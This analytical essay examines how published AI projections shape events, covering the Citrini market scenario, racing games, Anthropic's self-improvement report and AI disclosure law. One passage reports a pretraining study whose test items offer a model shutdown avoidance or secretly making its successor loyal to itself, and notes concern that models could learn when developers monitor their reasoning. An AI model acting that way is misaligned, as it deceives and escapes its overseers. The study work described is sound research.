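When a warning prompts effective action, the disaster does not happen and the warning looks wrong. No disaster follows a false warning either, so its publisher can always claim that the action worked.

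The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence either way. Suppose an analyst gives a warning an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, disaster is 80 per cent likely without action and 10 per cent likely with it. If it is unsound, there is no danger at all. People act, and nothing happens. The analyst should then put the chance that the warning was sound at

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

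or 47 per cent, barely less than before. But if a similar country had ignored the warning and also escaped, that alone would have cut the figure from 50 per cent to 17.

The most informative cases are those where people did not act. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Some countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had repaired.

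When there is no such comparison, evidence about the mechanism can help show whether a warning was sound. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in aerosols and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. By then scientists had found severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which they traced to these chemicals, and the ozone layer later began to recover as the chemicals declined. This evidence supported the warning even though the worst losses never came.

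White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. Merton argued that exclusion itself led many Black workers to break strikes, because it left them with little other work. As evidence, he pointed out that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black members.

If no AI take-off happens by 2030, judging the warnings will require evidence of whether developers limited automated research because of them, and whether progress accelerated out of control at any developer that set no limits. If no developer limited this research and progress stayed steady, the warnings were probably wrong about how a take-off would happen.

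### The Citrini essay

In February 2026 a scenario appeared to move the stock market within a day. James van Geelen's small firm, Citrini Research, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", on Sunday 22 February. The scenario, which uses an idea from the investor Alap Shah, is written as an investment memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026.

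The crisis develops in five steps:

1. AI agents become good enough for companies to replace office workers and software that they used to buy.
2. Companies lay off staff and spend much of the savings on more AI.
3. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and make cuts of their own.
4. Software companies default on private loans, life insurers that hold those loans suffer losses, and even the safest mortgages start to look doubtful.
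5. Politicians argue about a response while the losses grow.

The third step depends on who loses their jobs. Citrini Research states that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and assumes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. In one example, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. In the scenario, AI shopping agents avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent, which hurts Mastercard, Visa and especially American Express.

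In the preface, the writers call all this "a scenario, not a prediction", and at the end they return to February 2026 to say that the spiral has not begun and that parts of the story will not come true. But they also say they are "equally certain" that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate, which is a prediction. They give no probability for the crisis.

News coverage dropped the scenario's label within a day. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) had the S&P 500 dropping 38 per cent from its 2026 highs by June 2028. Those highs were also hypothetical. In the scenario, the index first climbs to about 8,000, then falls 38 per cent to about 4,960, which was 28 per cent below its real level that weekend.

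On 24 February the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). Flight cited job advertisements for software engineers, which had risen 11 per cent in a year, and surveys in which daily use of generative AI at work looked stable. Flight argued that new technologies spread slowly at first and level off later, and that replacing office workers on this scale would require far more computing power. The price of that computing power might rise until employing people was cheaper.

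Flight also addressed demand, arguing that higher productivity raises somebody's income and that the owners of AI would spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them. By this argument, a lasting slump would require adoption to speed up, AI to replace nearly all labour, governments to do nothing, investment to absorb very little of the profits, and computing power to grow without limit.

That list is the best part of the rebuttal, because readers can watch for each condition. The job figures are weaker evidence, since the headline economic numbers in the scenario stay good until October 2026. Flight was right that total demand cannot collapse while measured output keeps rising. This is a problem for the essay's "Ghost GDP", which is output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. But the scenario also has the economy shrinking by mid-2027, and demand and output can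 fall together without breaking any accounting rule.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that output per person grew during Britain's early industrialisation while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". This precedent supports the early stages of Citrini's essay, in which profits rise and workers fall behind, much better than it supports the crash.

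### Did the essay cause the falls?

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 per cent. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) blamed the essay for the Dow's fall but said uncertainty over tariffs also played a part. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that a self-published work of fiction may have "partly caused" that week's dip.

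There was plenty of other news. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had ruled against President Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, and he had announced a temporary 10 per cent tariff instead, which he raised to 15 per cent on the Saturday. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) also mentions rising tension between the United States and Iran. Anthropic had also announced that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use and that earns IBM money.

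The table sets some of the day's falls, mostly from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), beside the news that could explain them.

| Company | Fall | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 9.9% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code; general fear about software |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Its software holdings; news that a rival, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals; the essay |
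| American Express | 7.2% | The essay's story about card fees and high earners |
| Williams-Sonoma (furniture) | 6.0% | Tariffs on imports |

IBM's fall, its worst in a day since 2000, has a much more direct explanation than van Geelen's essay. Yet TechCentral.ie's *Dark AI worldview frightens US stock markets* (2026) reported that people had linked IBM's fall to the essay as well. The fall accounts for about 200 of the 822 points the Dow lost, because that index gives more weight to companies with higher share prices.

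Fear of AI had already caused a larger fall ten days before Citrini's essay came out, so such a fall could clearly happen without the essay. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.6 per cent on 12 February as investors sold companies that AI might harm.

The timing of the fall does not show whether the tariff rise or the essay caused it. Both were public before the market opened on Monday, but Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it fell. The essay may have needed a few hours to spread through news reports. Sosnick, a market strategist, relayed the view that the essay was the immediate cause but admitted to not having read it.

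Economists usually approach such questions with an event study, which compares each share's return with the return they would have expected given the whole market's movement:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. If American Express has a β of 1.2, a 1 per cent fall in the market would explain a 1.2 per cent fall in its share price, leaving 6 points unexplained. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes such a study of AI capability announcements, on the hypothesis that their effect on a company depends on how exposed its revenues or costs are. The method works badly when several announcements arrive together, as they did here.

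The falls in Mastercard (5.8 per cent) and Visa (4.5 per cent) are the best evidence that the essay mattered, because neither tariffs nor COBOL explains them well. The essay named both payment companies and gave investors a new reason to sell their shares. It probably caused a good part of those falls, added to existing fears about software and private lending, and had little to do with the falls in IBM and furniture shares. Nobody has shown how much of the S&P 500's fall it caused.

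Even if the essay caused the whole 1 per cent fall in the index, investors need not have panicked. If they expected the crisis to leave the index 28 per cent lower, and no change otherwise, raising their estimate of its probability by about 4 percentage points would be enough to produce that fall. According to Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on his viral AI doom scenario*, an automated summary of a podcast interview, the scenario was meant to have a 10 to 15 per cent chance. If that is accurate, the essay should have included the figure.

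In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic, so the comparison may fit better than Krugman intended. In both cases, a story about fiction fooling the public was more exciting than a list of causes.

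According to Oninvest, Van Geelen later told Bloomberg that he would not have made the essay free if he had known shares would react. He thought it had triggered a reaction among investors who were already worried. A paywall would have reduced the audience, but it would also have let paying subscribers trade before everyone else.

None of this fulfilled the scenario, which is about mass unemployment in 2028, but the essay could still contribute to it. In the scenario, boards put pressure on software companies whose shares have fallen, and the companies cut staff and buy more AI. If the essay lowered real software companies' share prices, it made this slightly more likely. It could also help prevent the scenario if lenders read it and stop making risky loans to software companies before the losses build up.

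### Projections and racing

Merton also describes two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's defensive moves as threats, both build up their weapons, and the build-up helps cause the war. A projection that superintelligence is close, and that whoever builds it first will dominate, could similarly persuade developers to hurry and governments to let them.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate a related risk, that competition would erode safety standards and speed up AI development. The GPT-4 system card (March 2023) reports that the company asked expert forecasters how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect this "acceleration risk". The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI delayed the launch by another six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent eight months on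 safety work and did not wait another six months.

The card also warned that keeping publicity quiet has limited effect when a model gives the public new abilities. ChatGPT had shown this a few months earlier, when OpenAI released it as a "research preview" and it attracted tens of millions of users within weeks. OpenAI did not publish the forecasters' numbers, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the launch had been later. The exercise also concerned the release of a product, which rivals can use and lose customers to, whereas a published projection only gives them a reason to expect a product.

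Later evidence about the effects of projections themselves is limited. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that called AGI by 2027 plausible and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. This sequence is consistent with the idea that projections encourage racing, but the commission had many other reasons to worry about China.

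The Cold War "missile gap" is a clearer case. In the late 1950s, US agencies projected that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force. Other pressures also drove the US build-up, but the mistaken projection made it much easier to defend politically.

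### Projections and restraint

A shared projection can also help rivals to hold back, because each has more reason to stop if it believes that racing would harm everyone. Whether that happens depends on what the projection changes. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race:

- If both hold back, each gains 50.
- A developer that races alone gains 80, and one that races against a rival gains 40 on average.
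- If either races, the risk of an accident costs both of them 40.

Racing alone is then worth 80 − 40 = 40, which is less than 50, so each developer prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it does better by racing too, because it bears the accident risk anyway.

Suppose a projection convinces both developers that the winner would gain 120. Racing alone is then worth 80, so each will race even against a rival it trusts. If the projection instead raised their estimate of the expected cost of an accident from 40 to 60, racing alone would be worth only 20. Holding back would become more attractive, but only to a developer that still trusted its rival. Believing in the danger is therefore not enough to make a developer hold back unless it also has some way to check what its rival is doing.

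The ozone agreement had the advantage that fairly few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. AI also has few leading developers, but no substitute offers the same rewards, and outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

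*AI 2040: Plan A* is better designed for this purpose than most scenarios because it describes an agreement and how each side would verify it. A scenario about a race that ends badly may convince readers both that the race is dangerous and that the other side will never stop.

### Scenarios as training data

Developers also train AI models on huge collections of internet text, which include published scenarios. Some researchers worry about "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model picks up from stories and safety papers that AI systems deceive people and seek power, then behaves that way when told it is an AI assistant.

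Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- an unfiltered model read ordinary web text;
- a filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the documents;
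- a third model read ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1 per cent of the total;
- a fourth read ordinary text plus the same proportion of invented documents about AI systems that behave well.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, a good one and a bad one. The bad action would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue its own goals. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The model had to choose between making the successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to those questions.

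| Model | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the evidence that stories of misbehaviour do harm is weaker than it looks. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 51 per cent is close to chance. The extra documents also had no effect in situations they did not cover. The filtered model did better, but its blocklist removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about dangerous machines, so the improvement cannot be credited to removing the stories alone.

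The evidence that good examples help is much more convincing. The benefit carried over to new situations and lasted through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the harm lasted when they added such stories only near the end of the initial training.

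All the questions had two options, and a model that picks the right answer in a quiz may still act badly when it controls real tools. The researchers ran each version once because of the cost, and left out some training methods that leading developers now use.

The third model's main stage of training included about 5 billion tokens of invented misbehaviour. A 50,000-word scenario is roughly 67,000 tokens, so this was equivalent to about 75,000 long scenarios. Publishing one more would make almost no difference, although a famous scenario also leads to years of articles and forum posts.

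Developers can also address the problem better than publishers can. They choose their training data, so they can filter out a scenario while people continue to read it. In this experiment, adding good examples worked better than filtering and lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Withholding a scenario would deprive officials and the public of it for a benefit that a developer could get with fewer drawbacks.

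Detail that a model could use is an exception. Tice and colleagues think it may still be worth filtering out detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model might learn when people are watching. A publisher could keep such detail for a restricted version and put a unique string of characters in the public one, so that developers who choose to look for the string could find and remove copies.

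### Where an effect is likely

A published scenario is most likely to change events when many people read or trust its source, when they can act at once, and when they knew little about the subject beforehand. Citrini had won a large following with early calls on AI and weight-loss drugs, and its readers could sell shares in seconds. Many had worried about software companies for weeks, but far fewer had considered what shopping agents might do to card fees. The essay probably had its largest effect there because it told investors something new.

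Whether a projection makes the event it describes more or less likely depends on what readers can do on their own. A depositor who expects a bank to fail can withdraw savings alone, and withdrawals bring the failure closer. An AI developer can also speed up alone, but if it slows down, it falls behind unless its rivals slow down too. An alarming projection is therefore more likely to start a race than a pause, unless it comes with a credible plan for coordination. A warning is more likely to prevent what it predicts when one body can remove the danger, as a government can when it gives an agency the power to shut down an escaped AI model.

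Leading AI developers already know much of what public projections contain, and more from their own tests, so an outsider's scenario probably affects their plans less than a rival's new model does. Officials and investors usually know less, so a scenario may influence them more. If a respected central bank published a scenario in which AI ruined particular lenders, depositors might rush to withdraw their money before reading its assumptions. The central bank could explain how the losses would spread without naming the lenders. Citrini, by contrast, named several companies harmed in its scenario and printed their ticker symbols.

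## AI developers as publishers of their own projections

The companies that train frontier models also publish projections about them. They have evidence that nobody else has, such as how a model performs before release and how much research it already does. They can also influence whether a projection's conditions are met. For example, a projection may be conditional on automated research speeding up AI progress from 2028, and a developer can make this more likely by giving more computing power to its AI systems that do research.

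Developers also gain or lose money depending on whether people believe them. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares not yet issued (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). A report that raised investors' valuation by 1 per cent would have been worth about $15 billion to Anthropic's shareholders.

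A developer can also face legal costs if its warnings are believed. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company's own published warning could help such plaintiffs show what it knew.

### Anthropic's three futures

The fullest projection by a developer so far is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's in-house institute and published on 4 June 2026. It projects that if the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, in 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. It then describes three possible futures.

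| Scenario | What happens | How likely Anthropic considers it |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | AI stops improving, but today's systems spread widely | Included "for completeness"; not likely |
| Compounding efficiency gains | AI does much of the work of developing AI, while people choose research directions and judge results | Where the evidence suggests "we're likely heading" |
| Full recursive self-improvement | AI systems design and build their successors, and people mostly oversee and check | "Plausible", if technical trends continue and AI acquires human-like ingenuity |

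This at least tells readers which future the publisher expects, which the UK government and the OECD did not do. But none of the scenarios has a date, and the second could be a stage on the way to the third. "Plausible" is also a weak word for something that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the report's two authors, considers more likely than not. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Clark put the chance of AI building its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. The company may not share this estimate, but the report could have printed it as Clark's own.

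Anthropic's case against a stall is weak. Its main reason is that every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve, which has not yet begun to flatten. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so the lack of flattening by June 2026 is little evidence about progress in 2028. The report also gives good reasons why progress might stall. Research judgement might not improve with more data and computing power, and chips or electricity could run short.

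The second scenario has a problem with its arithmetic. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which means multiplying each person's output by 100 or 1,000. It also cites Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the whole. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

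times faster. Elsewhere the report treats choosing directions, which people would still do, as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the whole process can never become more than 20 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. A gain of 100 times requires the human share to be 1 per cent or less, and a gain of 1,000 times requires 0.1 per cent. Perhaps AI would also help people choose directions faster, but the report does not say how much faster, and its largest figures depend on it.

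### What the internal data show

The report's best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code.

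Other measures give smaller gains. In March, 130 of the company's research staff estimated how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat too high too. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The three figures measure different things and all indicate a speed-up, but METR's twofold estimate is a better starting point than the eightfold figure for judging how much faster AI itself is improving.

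The report is most informative about judgement, which it describes as the main remaining human advantage. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unproductive approach and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researchers' choices. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about plus or minus eight percentage points.

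All these moments were ones where the person had gone wrong. A footnote gives the result for 127 other moments, where the person's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Let s be the share of a researcher's decisions that are strong. The model would then do better in

0.64 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

of all cases, which falls below one half once s exceeds about 32 per cent. Most researchers at a leading laboratory surely make good decisions more often than that.

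Some readers missed these qualifications. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement* reported that the model's next move beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, but did not mention how Anthropic had picked the moments. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, wrote that Claude could run its operating code 52 times faster than 11 months earlier. The figure actually comes from a test in which Anthropic asked its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic warns in a footnote that this is not a real-world training speed-up. The result is still impressive, because a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

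Anthropic also gave a team of AI agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the second scenario than for the third.

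The main text describes the time horizon as the length of task that models can "reliably" complete. This wording is hard to defend because the figure is for 50 per cent reliability, which only a footnote explains.

### The share sale and the charge of self-interest

On 1 June, three days before the report, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers suspected the report was an attempt to stir up excitement before the share sale. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" in a post quoted by Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

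The three-day gap between the report and the filing proves little. According to Axios, Anthropic had already committed in May to publishing detailed information on how AI was speeding up the company's own work. That commitment is enough to explain why the report appeared, but it doesn't clear Anthropic of the charge, because the company must have known by then that it might sell shares.

The fact that a laboratory has published a warning is weaker evidence of danger if the laboratory gains from publishing it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that dangerous self-improvement is close. If a disinterested laboratory would publish a warning 90 per cent of the time when it is close and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 90 per cent. If a laboratory with shares to sell would also publish 90 per cent of the time when it is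 close, but 60 per cent of the time when it is not, its warning should raise the estimate only to 60 per cent. The laboratory's self-interest does not reduce the weight of any evidence that outsiders can check.

It is unclear which statement would serve Anthropic best. Talk of self-improving AI may excite investors, but talk of losing control of it may frighten them and attract regulators. The Tech Portal reports that the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A company is unlikely to commit that much money just to fake a belief in continued progress. The commitment is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders fear losing control, since the same spending makes sense for a company that expects only healthy sales.

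The call for a pause is easier to explain by self-interest. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing down, and expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Leo Fan, the founder of a computing start-up, told the Miami Herald that a pause only a few laboratories could carry out begins to look like a competitive moat. A freeze would also preserve the current ranking of developers, in which Anthropic is near the top. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American he doubted the call was genuine. These are reasons to be careful about the policy, but they have no bearing on whether AI research is speeding up.

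Giansiracusa's other objection, about evidence, is the better one. He argued that AI writing more code suggests the technology is helpful, rather than a great leap. Anthropic did not respond when Scientific American asked about the criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought instead that Anthropic had understated the danger, because the report does not discuss new biological weapons or mention China, without which a global pause would be out of reach. Critics on both sides could argue from the report's contents without guessing at Anthropic's motives.

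Anthropic's control over the condition on its own projections is harder to assess, because its statements about slowing down have changed. In February 2026, Nolan notes, it dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In June it said it would pause if others did. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", whatever rivals did. Anyone projecting Anthropic's progress has to decide which of these statements describes what the company would do.

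### Targets and "cannot rule out" statements

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the target in October 2025, he warned that the company might totally fail to meet it. A company that sets a target is stating only that it will try, and it can do so sincerely whether it thinks its chance of success is 10 per cent or 90. If OpenAI published a projection with the same date, it would be claiming that such a system will exist by then if certain things happen.

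Outsiders can still learn something from a target, because companies spend money on their targets, and the spending makes success more likely. They could learn more if OpenAI also published its estimated chance of success, the computing power it has set aside, and any safety finding that would make it stop. Without published conditions for stopping, a company could meet its target when it should have stopped for safety reasons.

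The developer also decides whether it has met its own goals. OpenAI's earlier goal was to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* declared that the company had reached it by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet by OpenAI's own figures, its agents still failed most internal tasks of four to eight hours in October. Both claims can be true if the intern's tasks are better defined than the internal ones, but an outside judge might well have judged the goal missed.

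A developer may also say that it is unsure what an existing model can do, which is neither a projection nor a target. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Under the company's safety rules, a model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

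A "cannot rule out" standard places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Suppose strict controls cause a loss of 1 unit, and using a Critical model without them would cause an expected loss of 50. The controls are then worth having if the probability that the model is Critical is above 2 per cent. A company could therefore be right to announce that it cannot rule out a danger, and to act on it, while believing that the danger is probably absent. OpenAI acted by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

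On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Some readers may now take the next "cannot rule out" as a veiled confirmation. One case is not enough to estimate how often later tests confirm that a model has reached the level in question. Readers could estimate this if developers kept a public list of such statements, with the date and result of each later test.

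### What developers have to disclose

Only one of the main disclosure rules asks for anything like a forecast.

| Rule or promise | Does it cover future models? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, through estimates of when the developer will have a riskier model | Perhaps a summary; the regulator sees the full version |
| California's SB 53 | No forecast, though its procedures apply to new models | Mostly, but assessments of internal use go to the state |
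| New York's RAISE Act | No forecast, though its procedures apply to new models | The safety framework is public; incident reports go to the state |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Mainly existing models, including some used only inside the company | Yes, with redactions |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Future safety measures, but not future capabilities | Yes |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, developers sort dangerous capabilities into tiers. Measure 1.1 requires a developer to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate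 may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on other people's forecasts.

That is close to what a good conditional projection contains. But the developer sends the full document to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, the developer publishes a summary, with sensitive material removed, only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The industry's most carefully justified projections may therefore be ones that few people can read. The AI Office could publish the range of dates across all developers without naming any of them.

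SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, and a report when they release a new model. They also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from using models internally. A warning about automated research would most likely appear first in these summaries, which the public does not see.

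SB 53 also forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, with a penalty of up to $1 million. It exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest projection should therefore be exempt even if it turns out wrong. A company could be penalized, however, for publishing a reassuring projection that contradicted its own test results.

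New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither state asks developers when they expect their models to become more dangerous.

Anthropic's own promises are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are with their present safeguards. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the safety work the company plans, as goals on which it will grade itself. Neither document includes a projection of how capable Anthropic's models will be by the time the planned safeguards are ready, so it is hard to judge whether the safeguards are scheduled soon enough.

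### Securities law and the prospectus

In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies some protection when their projections turn out to be wrong. Investors generally cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without those warnings, investors still have to prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

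This protection, known as a safe harbour, covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". Congress wanted to protect companies with a track record. A company selling shares for the first time has no public history that buyers can use to check its optimism, and sellers know far more about the company than buyers do.

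Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact in a prospectus, or a misleading omission, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court gave opinions more leeway, holding that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. An AI company that wrote "we believe recursive self-improvement is likely by 2028" in a prospectus would risk liability if its leaders didn't believe it, or if they left out internal tests that pointed the other way.

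Companies still have some protection. An older SEC regulation, Rule 175, covers projections in a first prospectus if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and courts may dismiss claims where specific warnings accompanied the projection. The SEC also requires companies to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their results, so saying nothing is also risky. The easiest course for a lawyer is to say that the danger "could" occur, without giving a date or probability.

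The law also affects publications outside the prospectus. Before a company files publicly, anything it publishes that might stimulate interest in its shares can count as an illegal early offer. Rule 163A generally protects statements made more than 30 days before the filing that do not mention the share sale. *When AI builds itself* came out 144 days before Anthropic's public filing on 26 October. "We Must Pace the Frontier", the Amodei essay that Moran quotes, urged the whole industry to slow down and came out on 12 September, 44 days before the filing. After filing, a first-time issuer can rely on Rule 169 to keep publishing ordinary factual information about its business, but that rule does not cover forward-looking statements. A company therefore has the most reason to say nothing new about what it expects during the weeks when investors most want to know.

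Anthropic's prospectus shows what remains after this process. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they include AI models that resist being shut down and flaws that pass from one generation of models to the next. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the damage from a single catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure. A company only has to state in a risk factor what might go wrong, whereas in June Anthropic had ranked its three futures by likelihood.

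Self-improvement is also part of the sales pitch to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the form the company filed to register its shares, Zvi concludes that "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the form plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic therefore presents the same development as a catastrophe to avoid and a goal it must reach, without giving investors an estimate of how likely either is.

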